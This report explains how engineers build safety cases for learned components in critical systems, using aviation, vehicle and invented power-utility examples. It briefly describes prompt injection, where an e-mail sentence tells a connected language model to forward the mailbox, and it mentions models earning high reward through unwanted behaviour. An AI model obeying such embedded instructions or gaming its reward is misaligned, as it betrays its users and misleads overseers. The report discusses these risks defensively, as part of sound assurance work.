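# Designing safe AI-enabled systems for critical tasks that have no established security or robustness practice

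## Why practice for established software does not settle the matter

An AI-enabled system is an engineered system in which at least one component learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Aircraft makers, hospitals and power companies want to use such components in mission-critical tasks, where failure defeats the purpose of the operation or causes serious harm. Engineers who build conventional software for these tasks have standards to follow, some of them decades old. For many uses of machine learning, no suitable standard exists, and nobody has documented how the component fails, how people will attack it, or how much change in its surroundings it should withstand. Engineers who build these systems have to develop the practice at the same time.

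Several everyday words have narrow meanings in this work. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause, while security is protection against people who try to cause harm or misuse the system. A dam that is safe in every flood is still insecure if any visitor can operate its control panel. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some foreseeable conditions, so an uncovered manhole is a hazard even if nobody has fallen in yet. Robustness means staying within stated performance and safety limits when inputs or conditions differ from those engineers used to build the system. The claim that a model is robust is neither true nor false until someone states those limits.

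### Behaviour from data

Machine learning replaces written rules with a function fitted to data. In supervised learning, the kind aviation regulators have concentrated on so far, developers collect a training set of pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as a photograph or a row of meter readings, and each y is the answer that goes with it, often a label that a person attached by hand. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe training as a search for a function h that comes close to f, the unknown function that turned the inputs into the answers. The designers choose the general form of h, but training sets the many numbers inside it, called weights. A training program runs h on the examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After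 many repetitions, the result is a file of weights that encodes a rule nobody wrote and that people usually cannot work out by reading the file.

Developers want h to generalise, meaning to give good answers on inputs outside the training set. They need this because a single frame of high-definition video holds more than six million numbers, and no training set comes near to covering the possibilities. Good test results apply in use only to the extent that use resembles the tests. Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use, is therefore a constant threat to any claim about a learned component. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text and through further stages of training, but they too end up as files of weights. Paterson and colleagues wrote their method mainly for older and narrower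 models.

### What assurance of established software rests on

Assurance is the work by which engineers justify the claim that a system's risks are acceptable, and aviation has an especially strict form of it. Developers of airborne software must document what the program has to do, connect every function to a documented requirement, and show by testing that each requirement is met, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. The tests cover failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensors as well as normal flight. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that investigators have attributed no commercial crash on record to a failure in software certified under the governing standard, DO-178. That record covers only software failures, and a program can meet every one of its requirements and still bring down an aircraft if a requirement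 is wrong. Within that limit it is a strong result, and engineers achieved it through practices that each depend on some property of hand-written code.

Programmers and testers of established software work from the same written specification of what the system "shall" do. With a learned model, the training data replaces most of that document. Developers often use machine learning because people can perform a task, such as recognising a pedestrian at dusk, but cannot write down the rule they follow. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) calls perception algorithms "notoriously difficult to specify", and verifying them is even harder. Engineers can still specify limits that no output may cross, or an error rate that the model must stay under. But they cannot derive the right answer for every input from a document, so they cannot show that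 the model does everything it should and nothing else.

Neural networks also lack the traceability of conventional software. When a conventional program opens the wrong valve, an investigator can trace the error to a faulty line of code, and from there to the requirement that line was meant to satisfy. In a neural network, the investigator finds a long series of multiplications, all arithmetically correct. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes CoDANN II, a study of neural-network certification, which describes the link from requirements to implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also treats networks as systems that need not give the same output for the same input, which overstates the case. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input on the same hardware and software, unless its designers build in randomness, as makers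 of language models usually do. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace firms, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The difficulty is explaining why the network produced a particular output. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) observes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) that conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, and in a research plan it judges low-level traceability neither appropriate nor feasible for many AI technologies.

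Code coverage, a common measure of how thorough testing is, also fails for neural networks. Testers of conventional software check how much of the code their tests run, because an untested branch may hide a fault. In a neural network, every neuron contributes to some degree to every output. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage without showing how the network would handle other inputs. They also note that developers train a model on powerful machines with one set of tools and then run it on a small embedded computer with another, and this change of platform can itself alter results.

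Security practitioners rely on catalogues such as the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists recurring kinds of flaw and their known remedies. CWE-20, for example, is improper input validation, the failure to check that incoming data has the form the program expects. Developers can check their software for each flaw on the list. This method works only if programmers can write a rule that separates bad input from good. But if an attacker alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it, the image is still valid. It has the right size and format, and a person looking at it may notice nothing wrong.

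When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the vendor changes the faulty lines and ships a patch. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, conclude that the fragility of classifiers seems to be an intrinsic property rather than a vulnerability that vendors can patch. Training a model further on the inputs that fooled it often helps with those inputs, but it also changes weights that the model uses for all other inputs.

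A toy calculation shows why that matters for regression testing, the practice of rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing else broke. Suppose a model has two inputs, multiplies each by a weight of 1, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. Case A, with inputs 1 and −2, should trigger an alarm, but its total is −1, so the model raises no alarm. The developers correct this with a simple training step, adding half of each of A's inputs to the matching weight. The weights become 1.5 and 0, A's total becomes 1.5, and the model raises the alarm. Case B has inputs −1 and 3. With the old weights its total was 2, and the model correctly raised an alarm. With the new weights its total is −1.5, so the model no longer does.

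Retraining broke case B even though nobody set out to change it. A test for B would have caught this, and competent developers keep such tests, but the tests protect only the cases developers thought to include. In conventional code, an engineer can usually tell which modules a change affects and so which tests to repeat. Retraining has no such boundary, so all the evidence about the old model is open to question. The FAA separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency as saying that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken its original safety profile. Freezing the weights prevents this drift, but the model then cannot follow a changing world without a new round of assurance.

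Standards are the slowest of these supports to build. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how engineers, regulators and specialists carefully developed DO-178C for aircraft, EN 50128 for railways and ISO 26262 for cars, step by step. Each standard draws on experience with a particular kind of system. For machine learning, much of that experience does not exist yet, or companies keep it private. The standards body SAE wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* to explain why existing aviation standards cannot be reliably used for AI, as groundwork for a new standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European aviation regulator will at first accept no learned component at the two highest levels of assurance. New AI standards are appearing, but an engineer deploying a model this year may well find that none of them covers the task.

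### Three gaps that call for different work

People use "no established practice" for at least three situations: the technology is new, the task is new, or the attackers' methods are unknown. A team that confuses them can spend its budget gathering the wrong evidence.

Collins Aerospace applied new technology to a known task when it used a compact neural network, instead of a computationally heavy algorithm, to recommend efficient cruising levels to pilots. Pilots can ignore the advice, and Collins and the FAA chose the function for its low stakes, so that both could learn what evidence a network requires. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a similar case. Engineers had already built it as a large table that maps sensor readings to manoeuvres. When researchers replaced the table with a neural network, they could turn the existing requirements into mathematical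 constraints and check the network against them with a verification tool, Reluplex. For a known task, the work is largely to show that the new technology meets the existing specification. Bloomfield and colleagues (2020) warn that this approach does not extend to camera perception, which has no such specification.

A familiar technology can need as much attention as a new one when it is used for a new task. Havtil's *§ 14a Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, a Norwegian safety regulation, counts known products used in a new way as new technology. CCS Norway's *Developing Longship key lessons learned* describes an example from Norway's carbon-capture programme. The waste-to-energy company Fortum Oslo Varme chose a capture process that was already running at a plant in Canada. The evidence from that plant did not transfer, because its flue gas had a different composition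 and the Norwegian emission limits were stricter. The company therefore built a pilot plant and measured emissions, solvent decay and energy use under its own conditions before the process was deemed qualified. A vision model that had worked well in warehouses for years would be in the same position when first used in a mine. The work starts with describing the new use, and Bloomfield and colleagues (2019) point out that without a clear picture of the use, nobody can say how much trust the system needs.

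Attackers may also use methods that nobody has described yet. Prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in text it reads, was once such a method. At that time, a developer who connected a language model to incoming e-mail could have checked every message for malformed data and malicious code, and a plain English sentence telling the model to forward the mailbox would still have passed. Neither more test data from normal use nor a perfect specification of the task would have revealed the problem. It is more useful to search for such attacks and, since the search will miss some, to design the system so that a successful attack can do little.

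### Is AI just software?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has argued that established software security practice should carry over to AI. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, its officials Lai and Spring start from the premise that AI is a type of software, and say that much of the mystique around it distracts from ordinary engineering. They want manufacturers to build security in from the start and maintain it throughout the product's life. Manufacturers should also give flaws in AI products public identifiers as they do for other software, list models and training data in the product's inventory of components, and use programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Lai and Spring also argue that problems peculiar to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants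 to change a model's output can either craft a clever input or use well-established methods to break into the computer on which the model runs.

Paterson and colleagues state that established software safety methods are "not applicable" to learned components because those methods do not cover the steps developers take to produce such components: gathering and labeling data, choosing a model, and training it. New methods have to supply evidence about these steps. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a milder conclusion from two aviation industry studies, that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

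Bloomfield and colleagues ran something close to a test of the two views. They analyzed the source code of YOLO, a widely used open-source program that finds objects in images, which project partners had used in an early prototype of a speed controller for a golf buggy. Their tool was Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial static analysis product that examines code without running it and that developers of high-integrity software use on conventional programs. The 2019 article reports memory leaks, including files that the program never closed, and many places where the program handled memory without checking that the data was valid. It also lists possible divisions by zero in the training code, some of them in the loss calculation.

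The fuller report of 2020 adds a fault that could corrupt an image while the program was still processing it, so the classifier might miss an object or find one that was not there. The unchecked data could also lead the program to load weights that are wrong but plausible. To anyone watching the buggy, either fault would look like a failure of the AI, and an investigator who went straight to the training data would be searching in the wrong place. On this evidence, Lai and Spring are right that ordinary practice comes first. "Not applicable" is too sweeping if read as covering the whole component, since a network cannot run without a good deal of conventional code.

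If the developers fixed every fault listed in the same analysis, the program would faithfully load its weights and apply them to an uncorrupted image, but they would still have no evidence about whether those weights recognise a cyclist in fog. The analysts also did not establish which of the reported faults affected detection, and left that to a later walk through the code. The tool worked because YOLO is written in C and C++. The 2020 report found almost nothing comparable for Python, which developers use for much machine-learning software.

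Ordinary practice is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and CISA, read carefully, does not claim otherwise. Lai and Spring concede that AI-specific issues remain after all the standard work, and that inputs crafted to force a misclassification differ in practice from the usual failures of input validation. Their argument about priorities holds for attackers, who will take the easiest way in, but not for accidents. Distribution shift can make a model fail on a perfectly maintained computer with no attacker involved, so a team that postpones work on the learned part until the rest is secure may be leaving its largest safety risk for last. The FAA's rule of using existing methods except where they prove inadequate seems the better guide, provided that somebody finds out where they are inadequate. No single new technique covers everything the existing methods miss. *On the Applicability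 of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification research in which mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the architecture each met only some of the objectives.

### A power utility after a storm

The rest of this report uses the example of an invented regional power company, whose figures are also invented. The company loses lines in storms. To restore supply, its control room needs a switching plan, an ordered list of switches to open and close so that current flows around the damage. An AI model drafts each plan, and a checker, a separate and simpler conventional program, tests it against fixed limits before it takes effect. Control-room staff can stop any plan. If the checker rejects a draft or no draft arrives, the company uses its fallback, the action or state that takes over when the model's output is unusable.

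The hazard is that someone energises a line while a repair crew is working on it in the belief that it is dead, which can kill them. Many crews are out during the hours when the control room is switching most.

All three gaps exist here. Restoring supply is an old task with old rules, but a learned planner is new technology for it. Drafting plans during a storm, with half the sensors out, is a new task even for a planner that has done well on calm days. The model also reads field reports, and an outsider could have written or altered some of them, so they are untrusted input that may carry attacks nobody has described. The ordinary software work still applies in full to the checker, the network connections and the code that runs the model.

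CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, issued in December 2025 with agencies from several other countries, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It keeps familiar measures such as access control and encryption, and also addresses AI-specific risks, including prompt injection and models that grow less accurate as conditions change. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems. The model in the invented utility therefore only makes proposals.

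The company produces 400 plans a year, and its management has decided to tolerate an average of at most one dangerous plan carried out every ten years. That limit is 1 in 4,000 plans, or 0.00025 per plan. Engineers call this a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails dangerously on one request. It applies to the model, checker and staff together, so it excludes dangerous drafts that the checker rejects but includes harmless drafts that a faulty checker turns into dangerous orders.

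## Building a safety case where no standard applies

The invented utility has set a limit of one dangerous plan in 4,000, but no standard explains how to show that a learned planner stays within that limit during a storm. When a suitable standard exists, the committee that wrote it has already argued that certain activities make this kind of system acceptably safe, and an engineer only has to show that she carried them out. Without a standard, the team has to write that argument too. It does so in a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers now also write them for healthcare, high-rise buildings and vehicles with learned components.

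### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a common way to write a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues used it to look for gaps in the assurance of an experimental self-driving vehicle. A claim is a statement about a property of the system, such as "the checker rejects every plan that energises a line under repair". Evidence can be a test result, a design document, a proof or a record of past use. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. A claim that the team asserts without justification is an assumption, and the case has to label it as one.

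A claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute. The team therefore breaks it down into subclaims, and breaks those down in turn, until each one at the bottom is precise enough for a test or a record to show that it is false. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds of step, called blocks, which came out of a study of real safety cases. In the utility's case they would look like this:

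- **Concretion** gives a vague claim a precise meaning. "The planner is safe" becomes "at most 1 in 4,000 plans is dangerous and carried out".
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, for example by component or by type of storm.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one. The company may test a copy of the model on an office computer and treat the result as true of the copy in the control room.
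- **Calculation or proof** derives one value from others. If one draft in 50 were dangerous, the checker could miss at most one in 80 of those, because 1/50 × 1/80 = 1/4,000. (The 50 and the 80 only illustrate the arithmetic, which assumes that staff stop nothing and that the checker never spoils a harmless draft.)
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a result directly to a claim that is now precise enough for it.

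Each step also needs a side claim that justifies it. For a decomposition, the side claim is that the parts cover the whole. For a substitution, it is that the two objects are equivalent in the respects that matter. Fortum Oslo Varme, the carbon-capture company, would have made a bad substitution if it had relied on emission results from the Canadian plant, because that plant's flue gas was different.

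This method lets the team choose its evidence, which helps when nobody yet knows what good evidence for the task looks like. The team must still produce that evidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues were unsure whether the existing blocks would be enough for systems with learned components. They also doubted that a company could rely on a long operating record alone, especially if the system might be attacked.

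### Six stages for a learned component

CAE is a general method with no specific guidance on training data or weights. Paterson and colleagues at the University of York provide that guidance in AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). In each of its six stages, the team produces documents and results, then uses them to fill in a template for part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format in which goals correspond to claims and "solutions" to evidence. Their worked example is a detector that finds stop signs in a car's video feed.

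1. **Scoping.** The team describes the component, the system around it and the environment, and gives the component its share of the system's safety requirements. These do not yet mention machine learning. The detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres. It may report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
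2. **Requirements.** Engineers translate this into terms they can train and test a model on, covering both performance and robustness. The detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines how many signs it finds, how many of its reports are right and how closely it outlines each sign. It must keep that score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. A validation report explains why these requirements capture the original ones.
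3. **Data.** The team writes requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. It then produces three separate data sets, for development, internal testing and verification, with a log of how it gathered them. In the example the pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads do not have. It also adds synthetic pictures because too few show heavy rain.
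4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models and choose one. They hand over the model, its internal test results and a log that gives the reason for each design decision.
5. **Verification.** The model now faces the verification data, which the developers have not seen and which deliberately contains more than its share of difficult cases. This stage produces the results and a justification of the data behind them.
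6. **Deployment.** The team records what it has assumed about the hardware, the software and the inputs, repeats tests on the target computer (which in the example stores the weights at lower precision) and sets up monitoring.

The second stage seems the easiest place to go wrong. A combined score of 0.90 can hide a shortfall in one of its components, and Paterson and colleagues say that the team must show that meeting the score also satisfies the three original requirements. They list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. The 95% figure also needs care because it relies on the car having many frames in which to spot each sign. A branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so misses tend to be consecutive.

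Teams also have to be ready to revisit earlier stages. One group applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, and had to reopen the hazard analysis from the first stage when a new hazard turned up after deployment. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Other researchers have used AMLAS for an automatic braking system and a wildfire alarm, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works in practice.

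### When the model learns by trial and error

AMLAS assumes a data set to inspect. In reinforcement learning there may be none, because the model learns by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a numerical reward for good results. A utility could train a switching planner this way on a simulated network. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the six stages of AMLAS to such models, as AMLAS-RL. In the third stage, the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan in place of the three data sets. To meet the data requirements, the simulator must be accurate and cover the operating environment. Developers record the reward function in their log, since a model can earn a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. After deployment, the team logs the whole sequence of actions that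 led to a failure, because a single action may look harmless.

Imrie and colleagues tried their staged method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before its energy ran out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In 1,000 internal trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones, and collided in 7.56% of missions. These results met all three requirements, so the developers passed the system to a separate verification team, which ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the system missed two of its requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that development should return to the third stage. The example is also a good argument for having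 verifiers write their own plan.

It also shows how easily a claim can go beyond its evidence. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the tests report an average of 15.94. Many missions could exceed 20 steps with that average, so the internal trials never supported the claim. The printed formulas also contain errors. The codes for reaching the goal and for a collision are swapped, and the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so a crash would earn the vehicle ten points. The low collision rate suggests that the program was right, but a team that turns a requirement into a formula still needs a claim that the two match, and somebody has to check that claim.

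### Models whose abilities appear after training

Safety cases are harder to build for large general-purpose models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical safety cases depend on written specifications, known failure modes and a design that does not change after approval. Developers of a large language model discover much of what it can do by testing it after training. They often have no agreed right answers to test against, and a supplier may change the model without notifying the companies that rent it. Lee and colleagues classify claims, arguments and evidence for these conditions, provide reusable templates, and try both on an AI system that evaluates government tenders.

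Two of their patterns would help the utility. When there are no known right answers to check against, one pattern compares the new system with whatever it replaces. The utility could claim that the model's drafts are no more dangerous than the plans its engineers write by hand. But nobody ever certified the hand-written plans, so the utility would still have to show separately that those are acceptable. The other pattern handles updates by tying the safety case to a particular version of the model and reopening it whenever the version changes.

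AI developers have started to apply safety cases to training. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case for a training run is harder to write than one for a product because the finished model does not yet exist to be tested. Developers would have to argue mainly from earlier models, checks during the run and the controls around it. If Lee and colleagues are right that abilities emerge unpredictably, arguing from an earlier model to the next one is a substitution with a doubtful side claim.

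### Borrowing from partial standards

A team with no standard for its task will usually find several that cover part of it. Bloomfield and colleagues faced this with PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects the safety of connected vehicles. They recommend mapping its clauses onto the CAE structure and accepting a partial implementation that suits the project. A team can do the same with other documents by listing the clauses, writing down what each one assumes about the system, and marking whether the assumption holds for the new task. If it doesn't, the clause becomes an open claim that the team has to support some other way. A team that skips this step can comply with a clause whose rationale doesn't apply to the new task.

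Aviation has some of the most developed material to borrow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). On its page for the proposal, EASA describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The specifications respond to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

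On 3 June 2026, EASA released a wider concept paper for comment until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols, and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. None of this is binding yet, but a team in another industry can still use it. In the conference paper, EASA lists questions for applicants, including what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and whether the human role is realistic when things go wrong. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA wants developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate but gives no further guidance on how to do so.

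For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues when an industry needs guidance before a full international standard is ready. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an extension of the development process in the car standard ISO 26262. The extension covers hazards from AI behaviour, the boundaries of AI components, data quality and coverage, and monitoring on the road. Car manufacturers can follow it more or less as written, but developers of other systems have to work out which clauses depend on the system being a car.

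The invented utility might start its list like this:

| Borrowed clause | What it assumes | Does that hold for storm switching? | Open claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep verification data away from the developers (Paterson and colleagues) | There are enough recorded cases to set some aside | No, the company has records of only a few severe storms | The storm cases held back are varied enough to expose dangerous drafts |
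| Label the data accurately (Paterson and colleagues) | Experts agree on the right label | Not always, since several different plans may be sound | Engineers who work separately agree on which plans are dangerous |
| A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output (EASA) | The check catches every dangerous output | Nobody knows yet | The checker's limits cover every way in which a plan can be dangerous |
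| Manage security incidents (PAS 11281) | Someone notices the incident | Partly, since an altered field report can look genuine | Staff or software can detect a false field report before switching starts |

The row on EASA's tool rule deserves the most attention. EASA grants the exemption only when verification is full and independent, and the checker tests each plan against only ten fixed limits. The company therefore can't rely on the checker's review of every plan to justify having little evidence about the model itself.

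Some regulators carry out this procedure formally. Under US aviation law, the FAA issues "special conditions" when an aircraft has a novel or unusual design feature for which the existing rules are inadequate or inappropriate. The agency identifies the feature, explains where the rules fall short, usually invites public comment, and sets extra requirements that must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. The ordinary rules still apply to the rest of the aircraft. A special condition covers a particular design, so the FAA does not have to write a general standard before it has experience with the technology.

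In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the Boeing 787's large lithium-ion batteries, which the existing rules had not been written to cover. The conditions included a requirement that the design prevent uncontrolled rises in temperature. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston, and another overheated in flight over Japan nine days later. US accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell. The FAA's requirements were roughly right, but Boeing used weak assumptions to show that it met them. No agency writes special conditions for the utility, but the utility can write its own requirements before development starts and have an outside reviewer approve them.

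### A claim tree for the power utility

The table below shows the start of a claim tree for the invented company, with the evidence the company has before any trial. Claims 2 to 7 support claim 1, and claims 4.1 and 4.2 support claim 4.

| No. | Claim | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the conditions for which the company has approved the system, at most 1 in 4,000 plans is dangerous and carried out | Claims 2 to 7 | Unsupported |
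| 2 | The company knows the ways in which a plan can endanger people | A list made for hand-written plans | Unsupported for a learned planner |
| 3 | The model drafts dangerous plans no more often than the calculation allows | Results from calm days | Unsupported for storms |
| 4 | The checker stops enough of the dangerous drafts that the model produces | Tests with faulty plans written by engineers | Unsupported, since the model may make different mistakes |
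| 4.1 | The checker's record of where crews are working is correct when switching starts | None | Unsupported |
| 4.2 | The checker's code applies its limits correctly and never makes a sound plan dangerous | Conventional code reviews and tests | Supported |
| 5 | An outsider cannot use a false field report to get a dangerous plan carried out | None | Unsupported |
| 6 | When no usable draft arrives, the fallback puts nobody in danger | Drills in calm weather | Unsupported for storms |
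| 7 | The model in service is the version that the company assessed | A fixed copy, which software compares with the original at every start | Supported |

Only two of the nine claims have support, and both concern conventional software. This is normal for a case at this stage. The company can use the tree to decide where to spend money, probably starting with claim 4.1. If the model and the checker rely on the same record of crew positions, one wrong entry can lead the model to draft a plan through a repair site and the checker to approve it. More training would not fix this. The company needs a better way to track where its crews are, and it can use the tree to identify that need before training anything.

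Control-room staff do not appear in the tree because the company gave them no credit in its calculations. If it wants to count the plans they stop, it has to add a claim that they can recognise a dangerous plan in the time available, and find evidence for that claim. The whole table also depends on a side claim that claims 2 to 7 cover every way in which the company could exceed its limit. No test can establish this, so somebody has to try to think of a way that the table leaves out.

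### Arguing against one's own case

People who write safety cases often start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for material that supports it. The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft that caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the case had missed serious dangers and that a competent one would have prevented the loss. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for some thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed it over, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

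This was simply a bad safety case, but the format still allowed it to look finished. People can become complacent about a model with good benchmark results, as they can about an aircraft with a long service record.

The most developed reply is Assurance 2.0, a revision of CAE by Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) they report that existing assurance cases worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They keep the five blocks and their side claims, and add a systematic search for defeaters. A defeater is a recorded doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. It stays in the finished case with the response to it. The aim is a case that no credible new information would overturn. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how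 authors can also write counterclaims, or a whole counter-case that argues for the opposite conclusion. For example, someone at the utility could write a counter-case arguing that the planner will kill a member of a repair crew.

It is less clear how much this helps. Chen and colleagues, who build on Assurance 2.0, still count confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its limitations. To address these, they look for missing claims about people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment during requirements, testing and the period after deployment. These headings can lead authors to check places they might have skipped, but cannot establish that they have found everything there, so presenting them as a way to make a case complete seems too strong. Few engineers may be using Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a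 study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named it as a way to gain confidence in a case. The paper nevertheless applies the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, because it might allow useful comparisons even if it cannot put a reliable probability on the top claim.

Independent review is an older remedy. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do the job properly. An outside reviewer helps only if she has the time and skill to challenge the argument, access to the evidence behind it, and the authority to refuse to sign off. It also helps if she starts early, while the company can still change the design without much embarrassment.

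Authors can make her work easier by stating claims that a test could prove false. Almost no result would disprove "The checker is reliable in storms." A better claim is "In 500 replayed storm plans, the checker passes none that energises a line under repair", which is false if the checker passes even one such plan. The company should write this claim down before anyone runs the test. Even 500 clean results would be weak evidence that the checker meets a limit of 1 in 4,000.

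One defeater for claim 4.1 might be that a crew finished early, moved to the next pole and did not update the record. The company can refute it with evidence that this does not happen, change the procedure so that switching waits for a fresh confirmation from each crew, or accept the remaining risk in writing, naming the manager who accepted it.

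## Defining the operating conditions, the hazards and what robust means

The invented utility has to settle claims 1 and 2 in its tree before the others. Nobody has written down the approved conditions that claim 1 refers to, and the list of dangers behind claim 2 covers only hand-written plans. Engineers in an established field learn much of this from past accidents. The utility's team has no accident record, so it has to start from the harm it wants to prevent and work back to what each component must do.

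### A requirement nobody wrote

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

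The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had built in because they feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car hit her at 39 mph.

She was crossing outside a crosswalk, which Uber's engineers had not designed the software to handle. The software could extrapolate the path of a pedestrian it tracked consistently, but it never assigned the goal of crossing to anyone outside a crosswalk. Uber's staff knew that people crossed there, but nobody had turned that knowledge into a software requirement. Their test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people in the middle of the block, and the company trained operators for this situation.

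The NTSB gave the probable cause as the car operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and put this ahead of the missing requirement. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers already knew the details of the crash when the company made this estimate.

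In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They attribute the gap to an unpredictable environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human driver, for example, needs no written rule about pedestrians who cross in the wrong place. Engineers probably cannot close the gap for a system that works in the open world, but they can reduce it by restricting the conditions in which the system operates and searching systematically for what the specification omits.

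### Writing down the operating conditions

The operational design domain is the written set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For automated vehicles, the US Department of Transportation asked in 2016 that it include a speed range, types of road, a geographic area and environmental conditions. Uber's domain in Tempe had a top speed of 45 mph and covered urban and rural roads but not highways, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow.

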